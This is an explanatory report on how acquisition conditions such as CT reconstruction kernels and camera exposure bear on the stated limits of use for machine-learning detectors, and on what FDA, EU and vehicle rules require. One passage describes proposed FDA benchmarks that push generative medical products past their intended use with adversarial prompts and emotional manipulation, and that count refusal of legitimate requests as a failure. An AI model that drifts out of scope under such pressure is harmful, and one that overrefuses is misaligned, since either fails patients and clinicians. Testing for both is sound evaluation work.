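# Limits of use for machine-learning components in medical devices and autonomous vehicles, and how control over data acquisition affects whether they are met

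## What a limit of use is, and what lies between the world and the model

A limit of use is a maker's written statement of what a product is for and under which conditions it works. Medical devices and automated driving features both carry such statements. A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving features in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A limit is harder to write when the product has a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data rather than from hand-written rules. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out where it stops applying, but mostly has to test a trained model, and a test result holds only for the kind of input tested.

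The model's input is a machine-made image of the patient or the road. A different machine, or the same machine with other settings, would have produced a different image of the same patient or road. Whether a manufacturer can keep to its stated limits therefore depends partly on who controls how the image is made.

Two products serve as running examples. The first is a lung-nodule detector that a company sells to hospitals. A computed tomography (CT) scanner X-rays the chest from many angles, a computer turns the measurements into cross-sectional images, and the detector marks nodules in them. Nodules are small spots of tissue that are usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. Most of the details below come from the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance file for one such detector, Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI (FDA, 2026).

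The other is a pedestrian detector in an automated car, which takes camera images and draws a box around each person so that the planning software can brake. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses such a detector to show how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. The guidance translates this requirement into example figures of at least 0.93 accuracy in detecting whether a person is present and a position error of no more than 5 pixels.

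### Purpose, conditions, claims and warnings

The central term for medical devices is intended use, which means the purpose, users, patients and setting for which a company markets the device. EU law calls it "intended purpose" and derives it from what the manufacturer writes on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation (EUR-Lex). The US test is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Under the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the device's design and the circumstances of its sale can also show that intent, but knowing that doctors use the device in another way does not by itself give it a new intended use. Fujifilm's detector, for example, is intended for radiologists reading scans of people in lung cancer screening, with the software's marks in view as they read.

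Driving engineers use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions, such as road type, weather, light and speed, in which a maker designs a driving-automation feature to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE. An ODD doesn't specify what the vehicle is for, so a robotaxi and a delivery van could share one. An intended use can leave out the technical conditions. Fujifilm, for example, lists scanner makers (Canon, GE, Philips and Siemens) and slice thickness (under 3 mm) in a table comparing its product with an older one, outside the formal indications for use.

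J3016 defines the ODD as the conditions in which a feature is "specifically designed to function", but engineers tend to read this as a guarantee that the feature will work in them. In *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022), all 13 interviewees, most of them at automotive suppliers and carmakers, associated the ODD with guarantees of safety and performance. Evidence is still needed to show that a feature works in the conditions it was designed for.

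A performance claim is a statement of how well the product works. On 300 low-dose screening scans, Fujifilm's software on its own found 78.3% of the nodules (95% confidence interval 71.0 to 84.8%) and made 0.76 false marks per scan. The software is intended to help radiologists, so the more relevant result comes from 15 radiologists who read the same scans with and without it. Their average AUROC, roughly the chance of ranking a scan with a nodule above one without, rose from 0.768 to 0.835 with the software. Both claims cover only those 300 scans, and extending them to other scans requires a further argument.

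A warning tells the user about a hazard or something to avoid. "The camera may perform poorly in heavy rain" is a warning. Nobody can test it, because it doesn't specify how heavy the rain must be or how poorly the camera performs. Some statements fall between a limit and a warning. The South Korean company Coreline Soft sells a nodule detector called AVIEW. Its indications for use, which Innolitics reproduces in an online collection of FDA clearances, recommend limiting the product to Siemens SOMATOM scanners because most of the validation images came from them. This is a good reason, but a recommendation leaves the hospital free to use another scanner, and the company gives no figure for how AVIEW performs on one.

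A limit that a hospital or a car owner can act on must state the conditions of use, the level of performance within them, and what happens outside them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers all three in its rules for automated valet parking. The feature works only within a restricted operational design domain (ODD), at a top speed that the manufacturer sets at no more than 30 km/h. The manufacturer must name the smallest road user that the feature can detect and react to, and testers then place an object of that size behind curves and on ramps. If the system recognises misuse or damage, the car goes straight to a "minimal risk condition", in practice a safe standstill. Any check of a limit during use relies on measurements, which can be wrong. The rules make an exception for a car that only appears to have left its ODD, for example because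 of a brief positioning error, and let it continue once the system confirms that it is still inside.

Fujifilm's public summary has the first two parts but not the third. It contains no rule for a scan with 5 mm slices, so a reader cannot tell whether the software rejects such a scan, flags it or processes it as usual. The company's manual may cover this.

### From the patient to the model

The acquisition chain is everything between the patient or road scene and the model's input. In CT, it starts with a person lying on a table and holding their breath while the X-ray tube circles them. The tube's voltage, current and exposure time determine the dose. Image noise is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the dose, so halving the dose raises the noise by about 40%. Screening programmes accept grainier images in exchange for a lower dose because most of the people they scan are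 healthy.

The detector ring records a large set of raw measurements, each of which shows how much the X-rays weakened along one line through the body. The scanner's computer reconstructs the image from these measurements. In the classic method, filtered back projection, it filters the measurements and spreads each one back along its line. Newer iterative methods begin with a trial image and correct it until it agrees with the measurements. A filter called the reconstruction kernel makes the image smoother or sharper. A soft kernel suppresses noise but blurs edges, while a sharp one keeps both the edges and the noise. One scan can yield both kinds of image, and hospitals often store more than one version.

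Slice thickness comes next. A 4 mm nodule, the smallest that Fujifilm's product targets, appears in four or five 1 mm slices but only two or three 3 mm slices. It spans the full thickness of at most one of the 3 mm slices, so the surrounding lung dilutes its signal in the others. The scanner then writes the slices to a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The DICOM header, a set of descriptive fields, includes some of the scanner settings. The file goes to the hospital's image archive. Fujifilm's software collects it from there, runs the model and returns the model's marks.

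### From the road to the model

In a car, the chain from the world to the model begins with the scene and a camera lens, usually behind the windscreen. A lens with a wider field of view captures each object in less detail. With a focal length equivalent to 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres fills 68 pixels of image height (1.7 × 2,000 ÷ 50). With a wider lens of half that focal length, the same person fills 34 pixels.

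Exposure is how long the sensor collects light. Suppose the car turns towards the crossing at 20 degrees per second. During a 20-millisecond exposure, which is plausible at night, the car rotates by 0.4 degrees, and with the longer lens the person's image smears across about 14 pixels. That is nearly three times the position error that Hawkins and colleagues allow in their example. With a 1-millisecond exposure in daylight, the smear is under one pixel.

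The sensor's raw readings hold one colour per pixel. An image signal processor (ISP), which can be hardware or software, fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, corrects the colour balance and narrows the range of brightness to fit the image format. Each step has adjustable settings, which engineers have often tuned to please a human viewer. Compression then shrinks the image for transfer or storage by discarding fine detail. If developers train the model on compressed recordings but the car supplies uncompressed frames, the model's inputs in use will differ from its training data.

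Calibration relates each pixel to a direction in the world, given the lens and how the camera is mounted in the car. If the camera points one degree further to the side than the calibration assumes, the system places a pedestrian at 50 metres almost 0.9 metres from their true position. The system can then place a pedestrian who is on the pavement in the lane, or the reverse, even when the model's bounding box is perfect.

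### Conditions of the world and conditions of acquisition

Some of these conditions belong to the world, such as the patient's age, the rain or the time of day. Others are acquisition conditions, meaning the state of the acquisition chain when it produced one input, such as the reconstruction kernel or the exposure time. Raindrops on the lens belong to both kinds. The two kinds also influence each other. For example, a camera lengthens its exposure as the light fades, and many scanners raise the dose for a larger patient.

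Makers usually describe the world more fully than they describe how the data are acquired. Fujifilm tabulates the age, sex, race and US region of its test patients, though race is missing for 154 of the 300. It also tabulates scanner maker and slice thickness, but gives no kernel, tube voltage or dose setting. It does state that all scans followed the screening protocols of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which narrows the possible settings. Similarly, Hawkins and colleagues give example requirements for a pedestrian detector to cope with a defined range of lighting and any pose, but set no range for exposure or ISP settings. Elsewhere in their guidance, they do ask that sensor positions in the data represent those on the vehicle, and that makers of X-ray-based screening systems define the allowable device types and configurations.

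Habit explains part of this. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, observes that medical imaging researchers design their validation around patient factors and treat scanner settings as a nuisance to standardise away. Another reason is probably that users could do little with a limit stated in terms of acquisition settings. A radiologist knows the patient's age and a passenger can see the rain, but few users could name the kernel or the exposure time. In driving, the J3016 definition also emphasises the world, giving environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics as its examples. Most of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees considered that definition incomplete, and the main thing they found missing was the vehicle's internal state, including what its sensors can do.

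The tested range is the set of acquisition conditions covered by the evidence for a performance claim. It can be narrower than the documented conditions suggest. Fujifilm lists Canon among its four scanner makers, but only 13 of the 100 test patients with nodules had a Canon scan. If the software had found a nodule in ten of those 13, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 46% to 95%. Similarly, half of the test scans had slices of 1.3 mm or less, so the claim for slices just under 3 mm has less evidence behind it. Verifying a limit means showing with evidence that the claimed performance holds throughout the documented conditions, which a list of scanner makers does not do.

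### Fixing, recording and measuring

Acquisition control is the ability to fix acquisition conditions in advance. A carmaker has this control if it uses one camera model and locks the image signal processor settings, as does a hospital that allows only one protocol for screening scans.

Recording an image's state is weaker because it leaves the image unchanged, and a label describes that state only if it is accurate and detailed enough. Soliman compared scans of a phantom, a test object with known properties, that the scanner had reconstructed by filtered back projection and by an iterative method. The header's kernel field read "STANDARD" for both, since the field is meant to name a kernel and the scans differed in reconstruction method. In the same study, pairs of patient scans had different kernel names, B30f and B80f, which a complete header should distinguish.

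The remaining option is to measure the conditions afterwards from the image. Soliman used four features of noise and sharpness, computed from small patches of tissue, to tell two reconstructions apart. The AUC was about 0.95 on patient scans and 0.995 on the phantom, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Identifying the settings that produced an unfamiliar image is harder than telling known alternatives apart, so measuring the conditions only partly substitutes for controlling them.

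### Who holds each link

| Link | CT lung-nodule detector | Pedestrian detector in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Scanner maker builds it, hospital buys it | Supplier builds it, carmaker selects and places it |
| Settings at capture | Hospital, within what the scanner allows | Camera software, within bounds from supplier or carmaker |
| Raw readings to image | Scanner maker writes the software, hospital picks kernel and slice thickness | Supplier provides the ISP, supplier or carmaker tunes it |
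| Storage and transfer | Hospital | Carmaker |
| Calibration | Hospital and service engineers | Carmaker, later the repair shop |
| Model | AI vendor | Carmaker or supplier |

In hospitals, the company that makes the performance claim typically controls only the last step between the patient and the model. In the FDA (2026) file on two Siemens SOMATOM scanners, for example, Siemens's platform software controls the scan, reconstructs the images, and delivers them in DICOM format for use in applications from Siemens and other vendors. Siemens also offers the new version as an optional upgrade for scanners already in hospitals. Such an upgrade can change the images, and a separate company whose detection software reads them has no part in the decision to install it.

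Siemens has also sold its own nodule detector, so the same company made both scanner and model. According to a summary by Innolitics, the 2020 version had unusually exact limits: Siemens scanners only, 120 to 140 kilovolts, 40 to 120 milliampere-seconds (the current setting that helps determine dose) and slices of 1.0 to 1.25 mm. The hospital still chose the settings for each scan, so Siemens stated the conditions but did not set them. The 2021 version accepted scanners from four makers, 100 to 140 kilovolts and slices of up to 2.5 mm, according to Innolitics. More hospitals could use it, and Siemens's claim about the detector now covered a wider range of scanning conditions.

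A carmaker is in a stronger position, since it often chooses the cameras, decides where they sit and ships the same set on every car of a model. But it may not know each link well, because suppliers develop much of the sensing. Interviewees in a study by Heyn and colleagues reported that assumptions about operating conditions often go undocumented, that carmakers define the ODD in different ways, and that the developers of individual functions take too little part in defining it. A supplier can tune a detector to one exposure setting without the carmaker learning that the setting matters. The study centres on one supplier, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

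Valet parking can move part of the chain outside the car, because the European Commission allows the system to use markers and perception sensors in the car park. The manufacturer stays solely responsible for compliance, even if others help run the system. Aftermarket kits split the chain at another point. The US company comma.ai sells a camera-equipped driver-assistance unit that owners mount on the windscreens of cars from many brands. The company chooses the cameras and writes the software, but the windscreen glass differs from car to car, and the owner decides exactly where the unit goes.

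## What medical-device rules require manufacturers to document

The company that sells a nodule detector usually does not control a hospital's scanner settings, but device law still requires it to tell the hospital what the detector is for and how to use it safely. Binding law states this duty in general terms. The details about scanners and protocols come mostly from regulators' guidance on how manufacturers can meet the law and from voluntary standards written by expert committees.

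### US law

Manufacturers must first establish a device's intended use, because their other duties depend on it. The FDA infers intended use from the manufacturer's objective intent, so a company whose sales staff promote wider use cannot reduce its duties by writing a cautious label. Part 801 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers device labelling, requires "adequate directions for use" that enable a layperson to use the device safely and for its intended purposes. For a prescription device, such as a nodule detector for radiologists, the information must instead enable a licensed practitioner to do so, and it must include hazards, contraindications and precautions. A device that does not meet these requirements is misbranded, and selling it is illegal.

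Neither provision mentions scanners or image reconstruction, so manufacturers and reviewers must work out how much a radiologist needs to know about them. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) suggests that a manufacturer could satisfy the rule by explaining the model, its performance and how it fits into the device. The draft does not treat a label that omits acquisition settings as unlawful.

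US law also requires evidence. Until February 2026, the quality system regulation required manufacturers to validate a design against user needs and intended uses, and to test production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. The FDA has since replaced most of that regulation with a reference to ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management whose requirements it considers substantially similar. The standard is otherwise voluntary, but the reference makes it binding on companies that sell devices in the United States. A manufacturer that widens a device's intended use therefore has more to validate, as Siemens did when it opened its nodule detector to other manufacturers' scanners.

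### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance has the most detailed list of what a manufacturer should document about a learned component. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. Companies still have a strong reason to follow FDA guidance, because the agency also decides on their applications.

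If a product uses images from another medical device as input, the FDA asks the manufacturer to name either the specific compatible devices or a device specification, along with the acceptable acquisition protocols. This information should appear in both the application and the labelling that the hospital receives.

A hospital can easily check a list of scanner models, but a software upgrade may change the images without changing the model name, and two scanners of the same model can differ. According to MedTech Dive, a speaker named Dreyer told an FDA advisory meeting that his organisation had 2,000 scanners, that "none of them are the same", and that expecting one AI device to work on all of them was unrealistic. A specification, such as slices under 3 mm with a soft kernel at 100 to 140 kilovolts, could cover scanners that nobody has built yet. The manufacturer would then have to show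 that any scanner within those values produces images similar enough for the machine-learning model, which is much harder than proving performance on four named machines.

The FDA also wants instructions for every step users must take to prepare inputs before the model runs, and a description of the skills these users need. The steps should match those in the validation study. If a technologist picked the right image series by hand in the study, but a hospital's archive automatically forwards whichever series arrives first, the study result would not apply to the hospital's use of the product, even if the scanner, patients and model were the same.

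The installation instructions should also help a hospital check that its data are compatible. The FDA's example is a field called "sex", which may hold sex at birth in one system and self-reported sex in another. Soliman's phantom scans showed the same problem in CT, where a hospital could match the header's kernel field to the manual and still send the wrong kind of image.

In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to disclose all known limitations, including those too mild to justify a formal warning. If the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users may want to know this when the model suggests that diagnosis. A manufacturer could likewise disclose a shortage of scans from one scanner brand. Asking only for known limitations leaves a gap, because a company that has never tested its detector on 5 mm slices knows of no failure at that thickness. The FDA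 partly fills this gap by also asking manufacturers to describe the validation data in the labelling, where a careful reader can notice what is missing.

Manufacturers should report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by important subgroups. The FDA considers it generally appropriate to split results by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment. An average can hide poor performance in a subgroup. If a detector finds 85% of nodules on the scanners that supplied nine-tenths of the test cases, but only 50% on the rest, its overall rate is still 81.5%. A hospital that owns one of the other scanners would learn little from that number. Each subgroup needs enough patients to give a useful estimate, and Fujifilm's Canon subgroup had too few.

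The longest part of the list concerns how the maker collected, processed and controlled its data. For both training and test data, the FDA asks for the names of the clinical sites, the period of collection, the size and limitations of each dataset, and the checks against human error. Under the draft, the maker should also describe the acquisition equipment and conditions, including "imaging and reconstruction protocols". Where this information is missing, as it often is for scans from old archives, the maker should explain why and justify using the data.

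The draft allows developers to clean training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records, but says they should process test data only in ways that represent the data the model will receive in use. If a company removed every scan blurred by breathing from its test set, the test results would apply only to hospitals that also remove such scans.

The manufacturer should keep the test data away from the model's developers, and the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA mentions at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate. One of its reasons is that a model can learn image features that are unique to one scanner. If all the patients with a disease went through the same scanner, the model could score well by recognising the scanner instead of the disease, and a test set with the same flaw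 would not expose the error. However, three hospitals can still share a scanner model and a protocol, so the number of sites is a poor measure of the range of acquisition conditions.

Under the FDA's draft, data drift occurs when the systems that produce a model's inputs change over time in ways that may affect performance but that users may not notice. A reconstruction upgrade on a hospital's scanner would fit this definition. For planned changes to the model itself, the draft refers manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA approve certain modifications in advance.

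The FDA received 46 comments on the draft, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, and two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), called for a comprehensive revision. MDMA wanted a second draft with another round of comments. AdvaMed objected to a single approach for all kinds of AI. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

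### A public clearance summary compared with the draft

A hospital can read the public summary that accompanies a device's FDA clearance before buying, and the manual later, but it doesn't see the manufacturer's full application. Fujifilm's summary for Synapse Lung Nodule AI shows how much of the draft's list is made public.

| Item in the FDA draft | Stated in Fujifilm's public summary | Left out |
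|---|---|---|
| Compatible input devices | Four scanner makers: Canon, GE, Philips, Siemens | |
| Acceptable acquisition protocols | Slices under 3 mm; all test scans followed the screening protocols of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine | Kernel, tube voltage, dose setting |
| Preparation of inputs | The software collects scans from the hospital's archive | What happens to scans with thicker slices |
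| Equipment in the test data | Counts by scanner maker and by slice thickness | Counts by kernel or dose |
| Patients in the test data | Age, sex, race, US region | Race for 154 of 300 patients |

The summary's omission of the reconstruction kernel matters most in daily use. A physicist who has only the summary can't tell whether the detector should receive the soft or the sharp version of a scan, or whether Fujifilm tested both. The screening protocols are only an indirect guide, because the settings used to acquire test scans aren't necessarily the range that Fujifilm accepts in use.

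The 2020 Siemens detector showed that a manufacturer can publish such settings without technical difficulty. A few nodule detectors are too small a sample to establish how common such disclosure is. But a hospital comparing products before buying one depends heavily on what each company chose to publish.

### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding law and is more specific than Part 801 about combinations of devices. Its Annex I requires the instructions for use to include the intended purpose (with indications, contraindications, patient groups and intended users), the performance characteristics and any remaining risks. If users are meant to combine the device with other devices, the instructions must give the information needed to identify those devices and any known restrictions on combining them. A CT scanner is a medical device, so this rule plausibly covers combining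 a scanner with a nodule detector. For software, the instructions must also give minimum requirements for hardware, IT networks and IT security.

Annex II of the regulation, which sets out the technical documentation, requires manufacturers to document software validation that addresses all the hardware configurations identified in their information for users. A manufacturer that adds a configuration to its instructions must therefore add it to its test plan too. It is less clear whether "hardware configurations" means only the computers that run the software or also the scanners that supply its data. Article 7 prohibits manufacturers from misleading users about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance, including by suggesting uses outside the stated purpose.

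The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no dedicated rules on training data. The EU's AI Act, which is also binding law, adds such rules for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. Software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs this assessment, so a nodule detector would be high-risk.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to document how they collected their data, where it came from and how they labelled, cleaned and otherwise prepared it. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Providers must also check the data for possible biases and for gaps that could prevent compliance. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also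 reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Article 10 doesn't mention sensors or reconstruction, but a screening programme with low-dose scanners is a functional setting in the ordinary sense of the words.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy against which the provider tested it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include specifications for the input data. This last requirement is the closest European law comes to the FDA's "acceptable acquisition protocols". Unlike the FDA's phrase, which is advice, it is binding, but a provider could argue from the words "where appropriate" that a general description is enough.

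Article 26 of the Act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as a hospital, to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. A hospital that chooses the kernel and slice thickness has that control, but it can fulfil the duty only if the provider has told it which kernels and thicknesses suit the model.

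These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied them to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a separate part of the Act's Annex I, where Articles 10 and 13 would no longer apply directly. If legislators adopt that proposal, similar requirements would apply to device makers only through later rules under device law. Until the Act's duties or such rules take effect, European makers document acquisition conditions under the Medical Device Regulation alone.

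### International frameworks and voluntary standards

Regulators from several countries coordinate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose AI working group published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* in April 2026. Manufacturers can use the framework as a checklist, but it is neither regulation nor guidance by its own description, and it doesn't imply that national rules will converge. The risks it lists include inputs unlike the training data, compatibility problems between systems, and poor performance where the context of use differs from the one in the validation study. Its example of data drift is a change in patient demographics, while the FDA's definition puts more weight on the equipment that produces the input.

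Both the IMDRF and the FDA refer manufacturers to ISO 14971, the voluntary international standard for managing medical-device risks. A manufacturer that follows it starts from the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The manufacturer then reduces the risk, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale.

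A hospital might send 5 mm slices to a detector designed for slices under 3 mm. Manufacturers can easily foresee this, because many archives hold thick slices for quick viewing. If the detector then misses a small nodule, a radiologist who trusts the software may overlook it too. ISO 14971 ranks the remedies. The best is to remove the hazard through design, for instance by training and testing the model on thick slices as well. The next best is a protective measure, such as software that reads the slice thickness from the DICOM header and rejects the scan, though this depends on the header being correct. Information for the user comes last, so a limit of use stated only in the documentation is the weakest kind of risk control under the standard, even though it may satisfy the labelling rules.

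ISO/TS 24971-2 is a voluntary technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The US standards body AAMI has a similar guide, which the FDA recommends in its draft guidance. These documents help a maker recognise hazards that an engineer used to conventional software might overlook, such as training data from too few scanners. They don't set a minimum number of scanners or an acceptable drop in detection rate, so the maker has to choose and defend these thresholds.

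IEC 62366-1, another voluntary standard, covers usability. The manufacturer first describes the intended users, patients and surroundings, then looks for situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, and finally tests the product with representative users. The nodule detector's users include the person who sets up the rule that forwards scans from the archive. If the soft and sharp versions of a scan have similar names, this person could pick the wrong one once and affect every later patient. A usability study of only radiologists reviewing finished marks would miss this problem. The FDA's draft counts people who install and maintain a device as users for a similar reason.

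### When the possible uses are too many to list

All of these rules are written for devices whose inputs the maker can describe. A nodule detector, for example, takes one kind of scan and returns one kind of mark. But generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, can accept almost any question about almost any patient. In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on such products. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy.

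Device testing has traditionally relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as writing that the range for generative products "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA also lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks. It tentatively proposes assessing competency, roughly as medicine does with doctors, who qualify without having seen every case they will meet.

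For the assessment, makers would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through standard non-clinical benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options ranging from tests on past patient data, through "shadow deployment" in a live workflow without affecting care, to prospective clinical studies. How much evidence a product needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

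Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists "scope maintenance and boundary adherence" as one of the ten proposed benchmark elements. Testers would try to push the product beyond its intended use with adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation or long conversations that drift off topic. Refusing legitimate requests would also count as a failure. A hospital can check a limit such as "slices under 3 mm" before the model runs, but here the model itself has to detect when a request falls outside its intended use, and a benchmark can only estimate how often it does.

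The benchmark elements Innolitics lists include little about acquisition conditions. The robustness tests vary the wording and order of the input and the length of the conversation, and the subgroup tests vary demographics, dialect, accent and literacy. Yet a generative product that writes reports on chest scans would depend on the same kernels and slice thicknesses as a nodule detector. Tests on real patient data could expose some of its weaknesses, but only for the scanners and protocols used at the participating hospitals.

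A manufacturer can also avoid the difficulty by keeping the product narrow. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics describes as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. Users can phrase their questions freely, but fixed rules govern the medical part. The manufacturer of such a product can still document its limits in the usual way.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to the summary of RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is about competency itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) rejects broad claims of competency and wants makers to show performance on specific tasks under defined conditions of intended use. Evaluators would identify where a system performs reliably, where it doesn't, and which uncertainties remain. The Chamber represents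 device makers and AI developers, who would gain from narrower tests. Its proposal would still make limits easier to verify, since a tester can turn "recognises when a patient needs urgent care" into cases and a pass mark. The list of tasks can also be finite even when the possible inputs are not. But testing only the listed tasks doesn't show how the product behaves when a user asks for something else, which is the reason to test the boundary as well.

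Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises a problem that affects both approaches. A maker normally derives its pass marks from design inputs, the written requirements that a product must meet, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write these requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, says this question should arguably come before any discussion of how to assess risk. The objection is strong, because a benchmark score can't establish that a product is fit for its purpose until somebody has decided what score that purpose requires. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which generative functions count as medical devices.

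The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this. It argues that a pre-launch study covers only one model version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is plausible for changes in data acquisition, which often happen after installation. But early patients would bear the risk of any failure that a study could have found. Lenz adds that the agency has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

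The agency also asks how makers, clinicians and institutions should divide the work of monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the groups consider the makers best equipped to evaluate them. This is a good argument about the model but a weaker one about images, because a hospital that switches its chest scans to a sharper kernel may be the only party that knows about the change.

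## What vehicle rules and standards require manufacturers to document

Carmakers state their limits of use mainly through the operational design domain (ODD). Two sets of UN rules from 2026, a growing body of EU law and several voluntary standards influence what it covers. Most of these texts cover roads, weather and traffic in far more detail than cameras.

### From a definition to a usable description

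SAE's J3016 standard defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions a feature is designed for. It introduces its examples with "including, but not limited to", so a company can add almost any condition or omit most of them. The definition gives no units or thresholds, so one company can classify rain as light that another would classify as heavy. Each ODD applies to a specific feature, so a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has two ODDs.

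J3016 also leaves it open to argument whether the ODD includes conditions inside the vehicle. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, an online collection of vehicle-regulation documents, China proposed the broader term "Operational Design Conditions" during earlier UN talks because the ODD did not cover the driver's status. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition* quotes a Chinese drafting note that would have limited the ODD to the vehicle's external environment and allowed a different term for the full set of conditions. A broader term could also have covered the state of the sensors, but the UN negotiators kept the narrower one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives their definition of the ODD as the conditions in which a feature "is designed to operate", which doesn't settle whether the ODD includes sensor settings.

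ISO 34503, a voluntary standard from 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing ODDs. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road type and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed), and specifies a format for combining them into an ODD. The standard is mainly for levels 3 and 4 on J3016's scale of automation, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. A level 3 feature drives the car but needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 feature can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A level 5 system would work everywhere, so its ODD would be unlimited.

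Much of this vocabulary comes from an earlier British specification, PAS 1883. The *OpenODD Concept Paper*, published by the automotive standards association ASAM, argues that simulation needs something more precise. It proposes a format for ODDs that software could read, in which every attribute would have to be measurable and verifiable. A company would write a limit such as "less than 2.5 mm of rain per hour" instead of "good weather." It could then check automatically which parts of its ODD no test scenario had covered.

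### A short ODD for the pedestrian detector's car

An ODD for an automated car with the pedestrian detector could look like this invented example, which uses the three groups in ISO 34503.

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped urban streets with marked lanes and kerbs; no tunnels or roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight of at least 2,000 lux; dry road; no rain, snow or fog |
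| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians, cyclists and motor traffic may be present; own speed up to 60 km/h |

The feature works in town in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 60 km/h. The speed and the dry road matter mostly for braking. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), if the car reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in about 31 metres, well within the 50 metres at which the detector in Hawkins and colleagues' example must find pedestrians. On a surface that allows only half that deceleration, the car needs about 55 metres, which exceeds the detection distance.

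Neither condition determines how the camera makes its image, and "daylight" constrains it only loosely. Daylight can range from 2,000 lux under heavy cloud to about 100,000 lux in direct sun. Car cameras usually have a fixed aperture, so their software compensates by changing the exposure time or amplifying the signal. On a dull day, one supplier's software might expose each frame for 10 milliseconds, while another's limits the exposure to 2 milliseconds and amplifies the signal five times as much.

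Suppose both cars have the longer lens from the earlier example and turn at 20 degrees per second. The pedestrian smears across 7 pixels in the first car's image and 1.4 pixels in the second's, but the second camera collects a fifth as much light. If the random arrival of photons causes most of the noise, the second camera's signal-to-noise ratio is lower by a factor of about 2.2. Both cars are within the written ODD, but tests with one camera are weak evidence about the other.

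The ODD also doesn't specify the settings of the image signal processor (ISP). Through the wider lens, a pedestrian at 50 metres is 34 pixels tall and perhaps 10 pixels wide, so strong noise reduction can blur thin legs into the road behind them. A software update could introduce noise reduction this strong without any change to the ODD. The ODD doesn't specify the camera's calibration either. If a garage replaces the windscreen and doesn't recalibrate the camera, the car can still meet the ODD's conditions of a dry street and daylight.

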